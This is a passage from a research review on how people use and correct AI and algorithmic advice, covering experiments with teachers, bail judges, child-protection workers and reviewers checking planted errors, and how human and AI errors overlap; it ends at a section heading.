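Neither hiring experiment shows whether people would have followed a biased colleague just as readily. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the same objection to the medical studies. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this question with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and they also varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, the student had four of five elements right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. A list showed which elements were correct, so teachers could easily work out the proper mark.

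The main result is that harsh marks led to a 22% larger "grading fairness gap" when they came from the AI. This gap is the distance between the teacher's final mark and the correct one, in either direction. If a student deserves 8 and the teacher gives 6, the gap is 2. Despite its name, the gap does not compare groups of students.

| Average distance from the correct mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
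|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Recommendation 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the difference between these averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. It becomes 0.30 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjust for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. For lenient marks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Accepting the recommendation unchanged would leave a gap of three points. Teachers therefore removed about 54% of the harsh error when they thought a colleague had made it and about 47% when they thought an AI had. The label made a difference, but most of the remaining error occurred under both labels, which partly supports the objection that wrong advice misleads people whatever its source. The experiment had no group without a recommended mark, so it can't show how many teachers would have misjudged the exercise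 anyway.

It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading the work, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

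If teachers are slower to correct an AI's harsh marks, an AI that underrates one group of students could harm that group more than an equally biased colleague would. The experiment did not test this, because it did not vary who the student was. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a follow-up to test it by giving teachers identical work under randomly assigned student names.

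### Judges who mostly ignored a risk score

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, and shows little sign that advice changes decisions much. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to estimate how likely the person is to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

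*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a trial in which court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even, which amounts to random assignment. The published results are preliminary and cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial.

The advice had a small effect. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the scores and 75.5% with them, so the scores turned about 19% of likely disagreements into agreement. Judges required cash bail about as often as before (25.2% of cases without the scores and 25.6% with them), because they became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

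Finding out whether the decisions improved is harder than in a laboratory. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after release on a promise. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solve part of this problem with the random assignment. Every person who would stay out of trouble is either released or made to pay bail, so

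unnecessary bail = all who would stay out of trouble − those released who did

Apart from chance, both groups have the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. So if the share who are released and stay out of trouble is higher in one group, the share given unnecessary bail must be lower by the same amount, even though nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of defendants were released and committed no new crime when judges did not have the scores, compared with 53.1% when judges had them. Unnecessary bail was thus about 0.7 points lower with the scores. The share of defendants who were released and then committed a crime also fell slightly, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together these changes would cut wrong decisions by less than two points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues,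 using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement.

They then compared the judges with the tool alone. The tool decided no cases by itself in the trial, so they could calculate only the best and worst results consistent with the data. The tool would clearly have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. When its recommendation differed from an unaided judge's decision, it was usually harsher. In 20.7% of cases the tool recommended bail and the judge released the person, while in 9.4% the tool recommended release and the judge required bail. Whether the tool's decisions would be worse overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against missed court dates and new crimes. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the judges were clearly better at predicting violent crime, but the comparison is less certain for the other outcomes.

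The evidence that the tool would require more unnecessary bail than judges was especially clear for non-white arrestees. For white arrestees, it was weaker when the outcome measured was a missed court date or a new crime. A tool that ignores race can still produce this pattern if the criminal records it uses differ between groups.

Little of this reached the final decisions. The counts published by Imai and colleagues give the following rates of release without cash bail:

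| | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| White arrestees | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white arrestees | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |

The difference in release rates between white and non-white arrestees did not grow, but the difference between women and men grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Imai and colleagues suggest that the scores made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores. They call this evidence only suggestive, and a rough calculation from the counts shows that chance could account for either change. The differences are not bias gaps, because they compare release rates rather than true positive rates.

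Judges therefore kept most of the tool's extra harshness from affecting defendants. They seem to have done so by giving its advice little weight rather than by recognising which recommendations were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that judges became better at overruling the tool correctly, either when it recommended bail or when it recommended release.

This worked because the judges were already good at the task. They had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job, family and ties to the area. A reviewer who has no such information, or who makes worse decisions than the AI, would lose accuracy by ignoring the AI's advice.

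The trial may understate the effect of the scores, because the same judges decided cases with and without them, and what they learned from one case could have influenced the next. But Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the use of AI in courts and also finds that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, to look for ways to improve it.

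### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers who follow only some of an AI's advice could still increase its bias if they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. In one experiment on evaluating teachers, people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

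Selective adherence is easy to confuse with ordinary prejudice. Suppose two recruiters each choose between a man and a woman many times without AI advice, and one picks the man 60% of the time while the other picks him 40% of the time. An AI that always recommends the man raises both figures by five points. The first recruiter now agrees with the AI 65% of the time and the second 45%, so the first appears to follow it more, even though the advice affected both equally. To show selective adherence, researchers need to know what people would have chosen alone and find that advice moves them further when it fits their stereotypes.

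By this test, the professionals in Italy and Germany showed no sign of following the generic AI mainly when it agreed with them. Those who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but this relationship was equally strong without AI, with the fair AI and with the generic one. If people had followed the generic AI selectively, their own preferences would have mattered more when they used it. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. That can be true of how often people agreed with the AI, as in the example, even if it did not influence them more.

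The American study had similar results. For high-status jobs, people's choices moved by 41 points when the advice always favoured white applicants and by 40 when it always favoured non-white applicants. Participants' scores on the implicit association test and their stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict their decisions.

One group in that study did the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. Participants who considered the AI's advice unimportant changed their choices by 4 points on average when it fully matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it fully contradicted them. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Perhaps people are on guard against familiar prejudices but do not recognise an unfamiliar bias. If so, reviewers would be worst at noticing biases that nobody has warned them about.

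In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) studied selective adherence with 260 participants and an AI that favoured either German or Turkish applicants. Wilson and colleagues report that participants relied on the advice less once they noticed it was biased. Reviewers may therefore be able to respond to bias they can see, but someone who handles a few shortlists a month, each for a different job, would rarely see enough of the AI's recommendations to notice a bias.

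## Do people and AI end up making the same mistakes?

People and AI systems fail on many of the same cases even when they work separately, and people who have seen an AI's advice make more of the same mistakes as the AI.

The overlap between human and AI mistakes matters because a reviewer protects against the AI's errors only by being right where the AI is wrong. A reviewer who is wrong on only 5% of cases offers no protection if those cases include every case the AI gets wrong.

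### How overlap weakens a second check

Suppose an AI is wrong on a share *a* of cases and a person is wrong on a share *b*. (Earlier, *a* stood for the share that the AI got right.) If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on a share *ab*. In general,

P(both wrong) = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are unrelated, positive if they coincide more often than chance would produce, and negative if they coincide less often.

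If an AI is wrong on 10% of cases, a person is wrong on 25%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 2.5% of cases. The person working alone would then be right on three quarters of the cases the AI gets wrong. If the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.4, both are wrong on 7.7% of cases, an increase of 5.2 points. The person would then be right on only 23% of the AI's errors, even though their overall accuracy is still 75%.

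A φ of 0.4 is stronger than it sounds, because the maximum for this pair is about 0.58 rather than 1. The AI makes fewer errors than the person, so the share of cases both get wrong can't exceed the AI's error rate of 10%.

Overlap in errors also makes agreement between a person and an AI weaker evidence that the AI is right. If there are only two options, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be wrong on only 3.6% of the cases where they agree, instead of its usual 10%. If their errors were correlated with a φ of 0.4, it would be wrong on 9.6% of those cases, so the person's agreement would be almost no reason to trust the AI more.

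### What advice does to the overlap

Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.41 between unaided people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini. They again scored people by the most common answer among three raters. On seven of the eight datasets, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though they were less accurate overall than either model.

To track how assistance changes the overlap, they define a measure called excess joint error:

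excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong)

This is the second term of the formula above, which was 5.2 points in the example. They don't report its value for each kind of assistance, but it follows approximately from their accuracy figures:

| | Both wrong if unrelated | Both wrong | Excess joint error | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and unaided people | 13.0% | 22.0% | 9.0 points | 0.39 |
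| Sonnet and people with its candidate answers | 13.3% | 27.6% | 14.3 points | 0.62 |
| Gemini and unaided people | 13.7% | 23.4% | 9.7 points | 0.41 |
| Gemini and people with its subtasks | 13.0% | 28.6% | 15.6 points | 0.68 |

When people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, they made about as many errors as they did unaided, but more of those errors were on items that Sonnet also got wrong.

The correlation between people and the model that assisted them was about as high as that between the two models. By this measure, a reviewer who has seen a model's advice is no more independent of it than a second model would be. The comparison is rough because the figure for the two models covers only the items set aside for testing. The study's other weaknesses also apply, including the lack of confirmed random assignment.

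### Three reviewers with the same adviser

Adding reviewers is a poor way to make up for a low catch rate if they all see the same advice. In the earlier invented example, reviewers of adviser B followed 98% of its correct advice and caught 20% of its errors, so each reviewer was wrong on 9.8% of cases. If three of them decided every case by majority vote and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be wrong on only 2.7% of cases.

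Their errors are related, though, because all three see the same wrong advice on the same 100 cases. Even if they never talk to each other, the result is much worse:

| Per 1,000 cases | One reviewer | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors uncaught | 80 | 90 |
| Introduced errors | 18 | 1 |
| **Total errors** | **98** | **91** |

The majority vote removes nearly all the errors reviewers introduce, because two of the three seldom reject the same correct advice. But it catches only about 10 of the AI's 100 errors, while one reviewer catches 20, because two of the three have to resist the same wrong advice. Voting makes the most common response more common, and here most reviewers follow the AI.

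This effect is milder in the data from Shi and colleagues. The figures below cover the 3,163 test items. The single-rater figures are averages of the published results for each dataset, weighted by number of items.

| | One rater right | Most common answer of three right | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 58.9% | 64.6% | 5.7 points |
| Candidate answers | 60.8% | 63.3% | 2.5 points |
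| Subtasks | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 points |

Candidate answers made the average rater about two points more accurate but the group of three about one point less accurate, so a study that scored only individuals would have missed the group's decline.

Much of the difference comes from CulturalBench, where unaided raters typed their answers freely, so some of their errors may have been formatting mistakes, which voting removes. On the factual questions, individual raters were right about 71% of the time with or without subtasks, but voting raised accuracy to 80% for the unaided group and only 77% for the group with subtasks. This comparison is fairer, but it covers 240 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

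None of the experiments described here reports how often people advised by the same AI settle on the same wrong answer. In tasks with two options, this can be calculated from the catch rate, but with more options it has to be measured separately. For instance, the film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues shows how many answers were wrong but not how many repeated the model's wrong answer. Advice can also lead people to make different errors, as it did for the three raters who each named a different Danish film director.

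The closest work is on forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a new form of social influence, in which many forecasters privately consult the same AI. Earlier research on crowds found that seeing other people's predictions can make opinions less diverse and the combined forecast less accurate. Private consultation may be harder to spot than conversation. If three reviewers consulted the same AI, a manager who knows they never discussed the case could easily mistake their matching answers for independent opinions.

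### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between the AI's advice and their own view can also mislead people. A doctor who suspects pneumonia from an X-ray may feel more certain when an AI gives the same diagnosis, even if that diagnosis is based on the same X-ray. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI advice becomes harmful because people overlook the evidence they share with the AI. In the model, a person has to estimate a number, and there are many equally informative pieces of evidence, or cues, about it. The person and the AI have each seen some of these cues, possibly including the same ones, and each reports the average of what they have seen. The person knows how accurate each average is and weights them accordingly, but wrongly assumes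 that the AI has seen none of the same cues.

Let τ₀ be the information in the person's background knowledge, τ_H the information in the person's cues and τ_A the information in the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The advised person's expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent. The second is the extra error from their overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. Without advice, the expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

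Comparing the two gives the main result. If less than half of the AI's evidence is already known to the person, advice always helps, however weak the AI is. If more than half is, advice helps only when

τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

and a weaker AI makes the person worse off than having no advice.

For example, suppose a person's background knowledge is worth two cues, the person has seen eight more, and the AI has seen four. The table sets the unaided person's expected squared error at 100.

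| AI's cues that the person already has | Error if the person ignores the overlap | Error with the best use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 71 | 71 |
| 1 of 4 | 82 | 81 |
| 2 of 4 | 92 | 90 |
| 3 of 4 | 102 | 97 |
| 4 of 4 | 112 | 100 |

In the last row, the AI's advice adds no new information. Someone who understood this would ignore the advice, but a person who doesn't account for the overlap counts four of the eight cues twice and gives the other four too little weight.

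The threshold rises with what the person already knows, so weak, redundant advice is most likely to harm experts. A better AI can exceed the threshold. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same kind of evidence. But if the person never learns to allow for the overlap, a good enough AI alone will outperform the person who uses it. When the overlap is very high (above 90% in this example), the advised person never outperforms both the unaided person and the AI.

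The paper does not test this theory on people, and the theory assumes that a person's only mistake is double-counting the overlap. The hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany gave their AI's advice very little weight, so double-counting was probably not their main problem. But Amin and colleagues cite evidence that people do make this mistake: experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected correlations between sources, and a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some situations.

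When a person's errors overlap with an AI's, even someone who reasons perfectly may not benefit from the AI's advice if they don't know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) find that if the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, giving the advice a small weight is guaranteed to help, as long as the AI tracks the truth to at least some known degree. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough and the person inaccurate enough to outweigh the correlation, so the advice is useful mostly because the person is bad at the task.

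Byun and Wilder compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the models' errors were positively correlated with people's. Prompting the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently eliminate it.

### Errors that outlast the advice

People who learn an AI's mistakes may repeat them after they stop receiving its advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reported this effect in three experiments. Two later papers repeat it with groups that never received advice.

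In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. The students first practised the rule with examples. Half then classified 60 pictures with an AI's advice, while the other half classified the same kinds of pictures alone. Neither group received feedback during this stage.

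The simulated AI classified 50 of the 60 pictures correctly. It misclassified all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. In the second phase, everyone classified 25 new pictures without advice.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran a similar experiment with 243 online participants. This time, pictures with 60% dark cells were the one kind that the AI always got wrong. Some of the participants who received advice first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on those pictures with 60% dark cells.

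| | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical students** | | |
| Advised | 35% | 26% |
| Never advised | 1% | 1% |
| **Online participants** | | |
| Advised, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Advised, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never advised | 4% | 6% |

In both experiments, people who had received advice without a warning kept making most of their extra errors after the advice stopped. The students also carried the AI's mistake over to pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen with advice. Students who had used the AI put 76% of these pictures in the category its mistake suggested, compared with 39% for students who had not used it. This suggests that the AI users had shifted the boundary between the two diagnoses, which affects more than the cases the AI got wrong.

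In the online experiment, more than 80% of participants who received advice said they had noticed errors in it, and on average these participants put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Although they knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, they didn't always recognise its errors. People also varied widely in how often they followed wrong advice. Participants without a warning followed it 35% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so some must have followed it nearly every time while many others rarely did.

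Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced inherited bias, because after the AI was switched off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the unadvised group, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the drop from 24% to 15% could be chance. In another of their experiments, which had no unadvised group, a warning had a clearer effect, roughly halving errors on these pictures both while the AI was on and after it was switched off.

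The task was artificial, and the online experiment lasted only about 13 minutes. It is unknown how long people would keep making a mistake they picked up from an AI, or whether they would still make it after feedback. A doctor who later learns the true diagnosis can correct the mistake, but a recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study in which clinicians' own decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

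Mistakes that staff pick up from an AI would also distort attempts to measure the catch rate. An employer might switch off the AI for a week to get a baseline for how staff perform without it. If they had already adopted the AI's mistakes, they would perform worse than they did before the AI arrived, and using that baseline would understate the harm done by the advice.

### Would a second AI be a better check?

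Advised reviewers share many of the AI's errors. Different language models also share errors with each other, so a second AI that replaces the reviewers or works alongside them may miss some of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, and reached 97% for two related models from Meta. Models tended to agree more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate.

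*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

The result would be very different if the models' errors were unrelated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers this theorem for AI. Under the theorem, if voters are each right more than half the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. For example, if fifteen models with unrelated errors were each right on 75% of two-option questions, their majority would be right on about 98%.

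A person who sees two AIs give different wrong answers has a reason to look more closely, but if both give the same wrong answer, nothing on the screen suggests a problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong.

A second AI can still be a better check than a person if it is accurate enough. Suppose the first AI and the second are each wrong on 10% of cases, with a φ of 0.6 between their errors. Both would be wrong on 6.4% of cases. If the second AI were replaced by the unaided person in the earlier example, who was wrong on 25% of cases with a φ of 0.4, both would be wrong on 7.7%. The person's errors are less correlated with the first AI's, but the person makes so many more of them that the second AI is right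 on more of the first one's mistakes. At these correlations, the person would be the better check only with an error rate below about 18%.

That calculation uses correlations close to those Shi and colleagues measured on tasks chosen to be hard for models, and the correlations may differ on other tasks. In their own data, where people and models were about equally accurate, people were the better check. On all eight datasets, unaided people got some questions right that both Sonnet and Gemini missed, so a second AI could not have replaced them completely.

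Adding a second AI's advice could lead people to make fewer of these corrections. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that several advisers help most when their errors are independent, and that people may conform to a majority instead of judging for themselves. Someone who ignores the correlation between two AIs' errors would also treat their matching answers as stronger evidence than they are.

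One item from the dataset of chatbot replies shows how two models can mislead people in the same way. A user had asked whether studies had found bad effects of music on hormones. The two replies were nearly identical, but one ended by asking whether the findings resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, probably because the film had come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the models nor the raters could see. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the other reply and treated the mention of a film as irrelevant. All three unaided raters agreed with the user, but all six assisted raters, three with Sonnet's help and three with Gemini's, chose the same reply as the models.

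## Which errors do people still catch, and which get through?

People catch an AI's errors most often when they know something relevant that the AI does not, when the advice looks clearly wrong, or when they can check it against a source in seconds. They more often miss small errors and errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise. This evidence comes from very different tasks, and no experiment has varied all of these conditions within a single task.

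### Wrong risk scores at a child protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records about a family to predict whether a child will be reported again or removed from home. It displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool also labels the investigation "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

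The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records incorrectly, often as zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

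| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers followed the mistaken label less often, though still in more than half of cases. They compensated much better for scores that were too low. Among families who should have had the "mandatory" label, workers investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low.

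The workers had information that the faulty score did not reflect, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have helped, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

These results don't prove that workers recognised the wrong scores, because workers who read the records carefully and gave the score little weight would produce much the same pattern. But they can't have ignored the tool completely. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk families before it was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the share of all families they investigated stayed at about 45%. Perhaps having a score prompted them to look harder at family histories, even when the score was wrong.

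The comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers recalculated the scores after some records had changed, such as who counted as the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could produce that kind of information, so some families may have a higher recalculated score because workers investigated them. This would make the workers look better at spotting scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores much less than the fault did.

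A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child. For example, a family with a mistaken "mandatory" label might have had a correct score of 17, and investigating could still have been the right decision. Investigators' later decisions give some independent support for the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

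Workers adjusted little for scores that were too high, except in the highest range. This may be sensible, since missing a child in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient. Reviewers may therefore correct different errors depending on which mistakes they most want to avoid.

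Introducing the tool did not significantly change the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a different method and found that the same tool reduced racial disparities.

### Better decisions without obeying the score

A randomised trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence that people can benefit from a score without simply following it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised past records but ignored the current allegation, so the teams always had important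 information that was missing from the score.

The trial included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The researchers used hospital records to see what happened to the children afterwards. The table compares families whose scores the teams could see with families whose scores they could not.

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury, per child | 0.17 | 0.13 |
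| Share of children among the 1% with the most signs of harm | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Investigated children on whom investigators found an injury | 6% | 11% |

The 21% fall in injury admissions is borderline significant (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The drop in the most severe cases is statistically clearer, but Grimon and Mills did not plan that test in advance.

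The teams seem to have achieved this by getting better at telling which children with similar scores needed a visit. They did not investigate more families, and they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate showed fewer signs of harm afterwards than when teams had no score, although this difference is only borderline significant.

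The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. With it, they more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often discussed whether a problem was new, urgent or part of a longer history. Each increase was about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's past, which left more attention for the current allegation. Consistent with this, nearly all the benefits occurred in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers can't rule out that any score, even an uninformative one, would have drawn attention to the family's history.

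Declining to investigate a child with a high score was not necessarily a mistake. The county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. Among the highest-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score, but only 0.1 above when they did. A rule requiring teams to investigate every such child would therefore have prevented less harm once they had the tool.

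Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored the teams' judgement and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favour the tool, this policy would not have clearly outperformed the teams that used the tool. The county would also have investigated many more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose on their own.

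The effects on disparities are less certain than the effects on harm. Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had more signs of harm than other children. The estimates suggest the score reduced these gaps by at least half, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the groups taken together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced it to an error in how their statistics software handled the calculation. They also found that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and that this gap largely disappeared with the score. But only 170 Black children took part, and some groups in that comparison had as few as 23.

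A second trial shows that following a score more closely can also work. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a risk score on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. But reports are a weaker measure of harm than hospital records. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell while the number of new reports did not change significantly.

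Both trials show that people with independent information can make better decisions with an imperfect tool. Neither measured how often people noticed the tool's mistakes, because nobody recorded which scores were wrong.

### Errors that look wrong

Reviewers without outside information may still notice that advice is implausible. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this by planting errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

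The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They used 26 of these errors in the analysis. Experts counted as having caught an error if they rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Undeserved praise (false positive) | 51% |
| Undeserved criticism (false negative) | 40% |
| Wrong by 2 points | 29% |
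| Wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| Wrong by 4 points | 55% |

The largest possible error on this scale is four points, which turns the worst score into the best or the reverse. Experts failed to object to nearly half of these errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

Even a 10% false alarm rate would produce many mistaken objections if the AI were usually right. Suppose it gave 1,000 scores and 100 were wrong. At these rates, experts would object to 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the correct ones. If an organisation sent every objection to a second expert, about two thirds of them would be mistaken.

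Noticing an error also had little visible effect on the experts' own scores. They changed 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct assessment. This small difference isn't necessarily a problem, because the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's assessment, and someone who was already right should ignore a wrong suggestion. The 44% is also not a catch rate, because an expert could object to the AI's score and still give a wrong one.

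Dong and colleagues probably made the errors easier to catch than they would be in ordinary use. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores. They also excluded planted errors that experts could not have recognised from the video alone.

One case shows how much that last exclusion may matter. A biology video wrongly placed DNA copying within the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. If it had praised the video's accuracy instead, these experts would have had little reason to object.

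The scores are also partly a matter of opinion. The experts agreed with each other only moderately before they saw the AI's assessments, and one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, set the reference scores. Some of the smaller "errors" may therefore be defensible judgements, which could help explain why experts objected to them less often.

### Errors that are quick to check

Checking a figure against its source should leave much less room for opinion. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed the original table, one figure and the rules for what counted as correct. The researchers had planted several types of error.

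| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Participants could find wrong digits by comparing two numbers. To notice a figure from the wrong year, they also had to read the table's headings. The third type of error was harder to catch because the figure was in the table and looked right but did not meet the definition, for example because it left out some of the company's sites. Participants missed more than two thirds of these errors, even though they had the rules in front of them.

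Participants also introduced errors because they lacked knowledge. One figure was correct, but to recognise this they had to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show whether the advice made people miss more errors. The rule-based errors may just be hard to catch, but they could still affect some companies more than others. Beck and colleagues point out that if reviewers miss errors in confusing tables, companies may benefit from reporting their emissions unclearly.

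Participants also rejected fewer figures when doing so took more work. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong did not matter either, which suggests that a few early mistakes are not enough to make people more watchful.

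### Checking debt cases with quotations from the files

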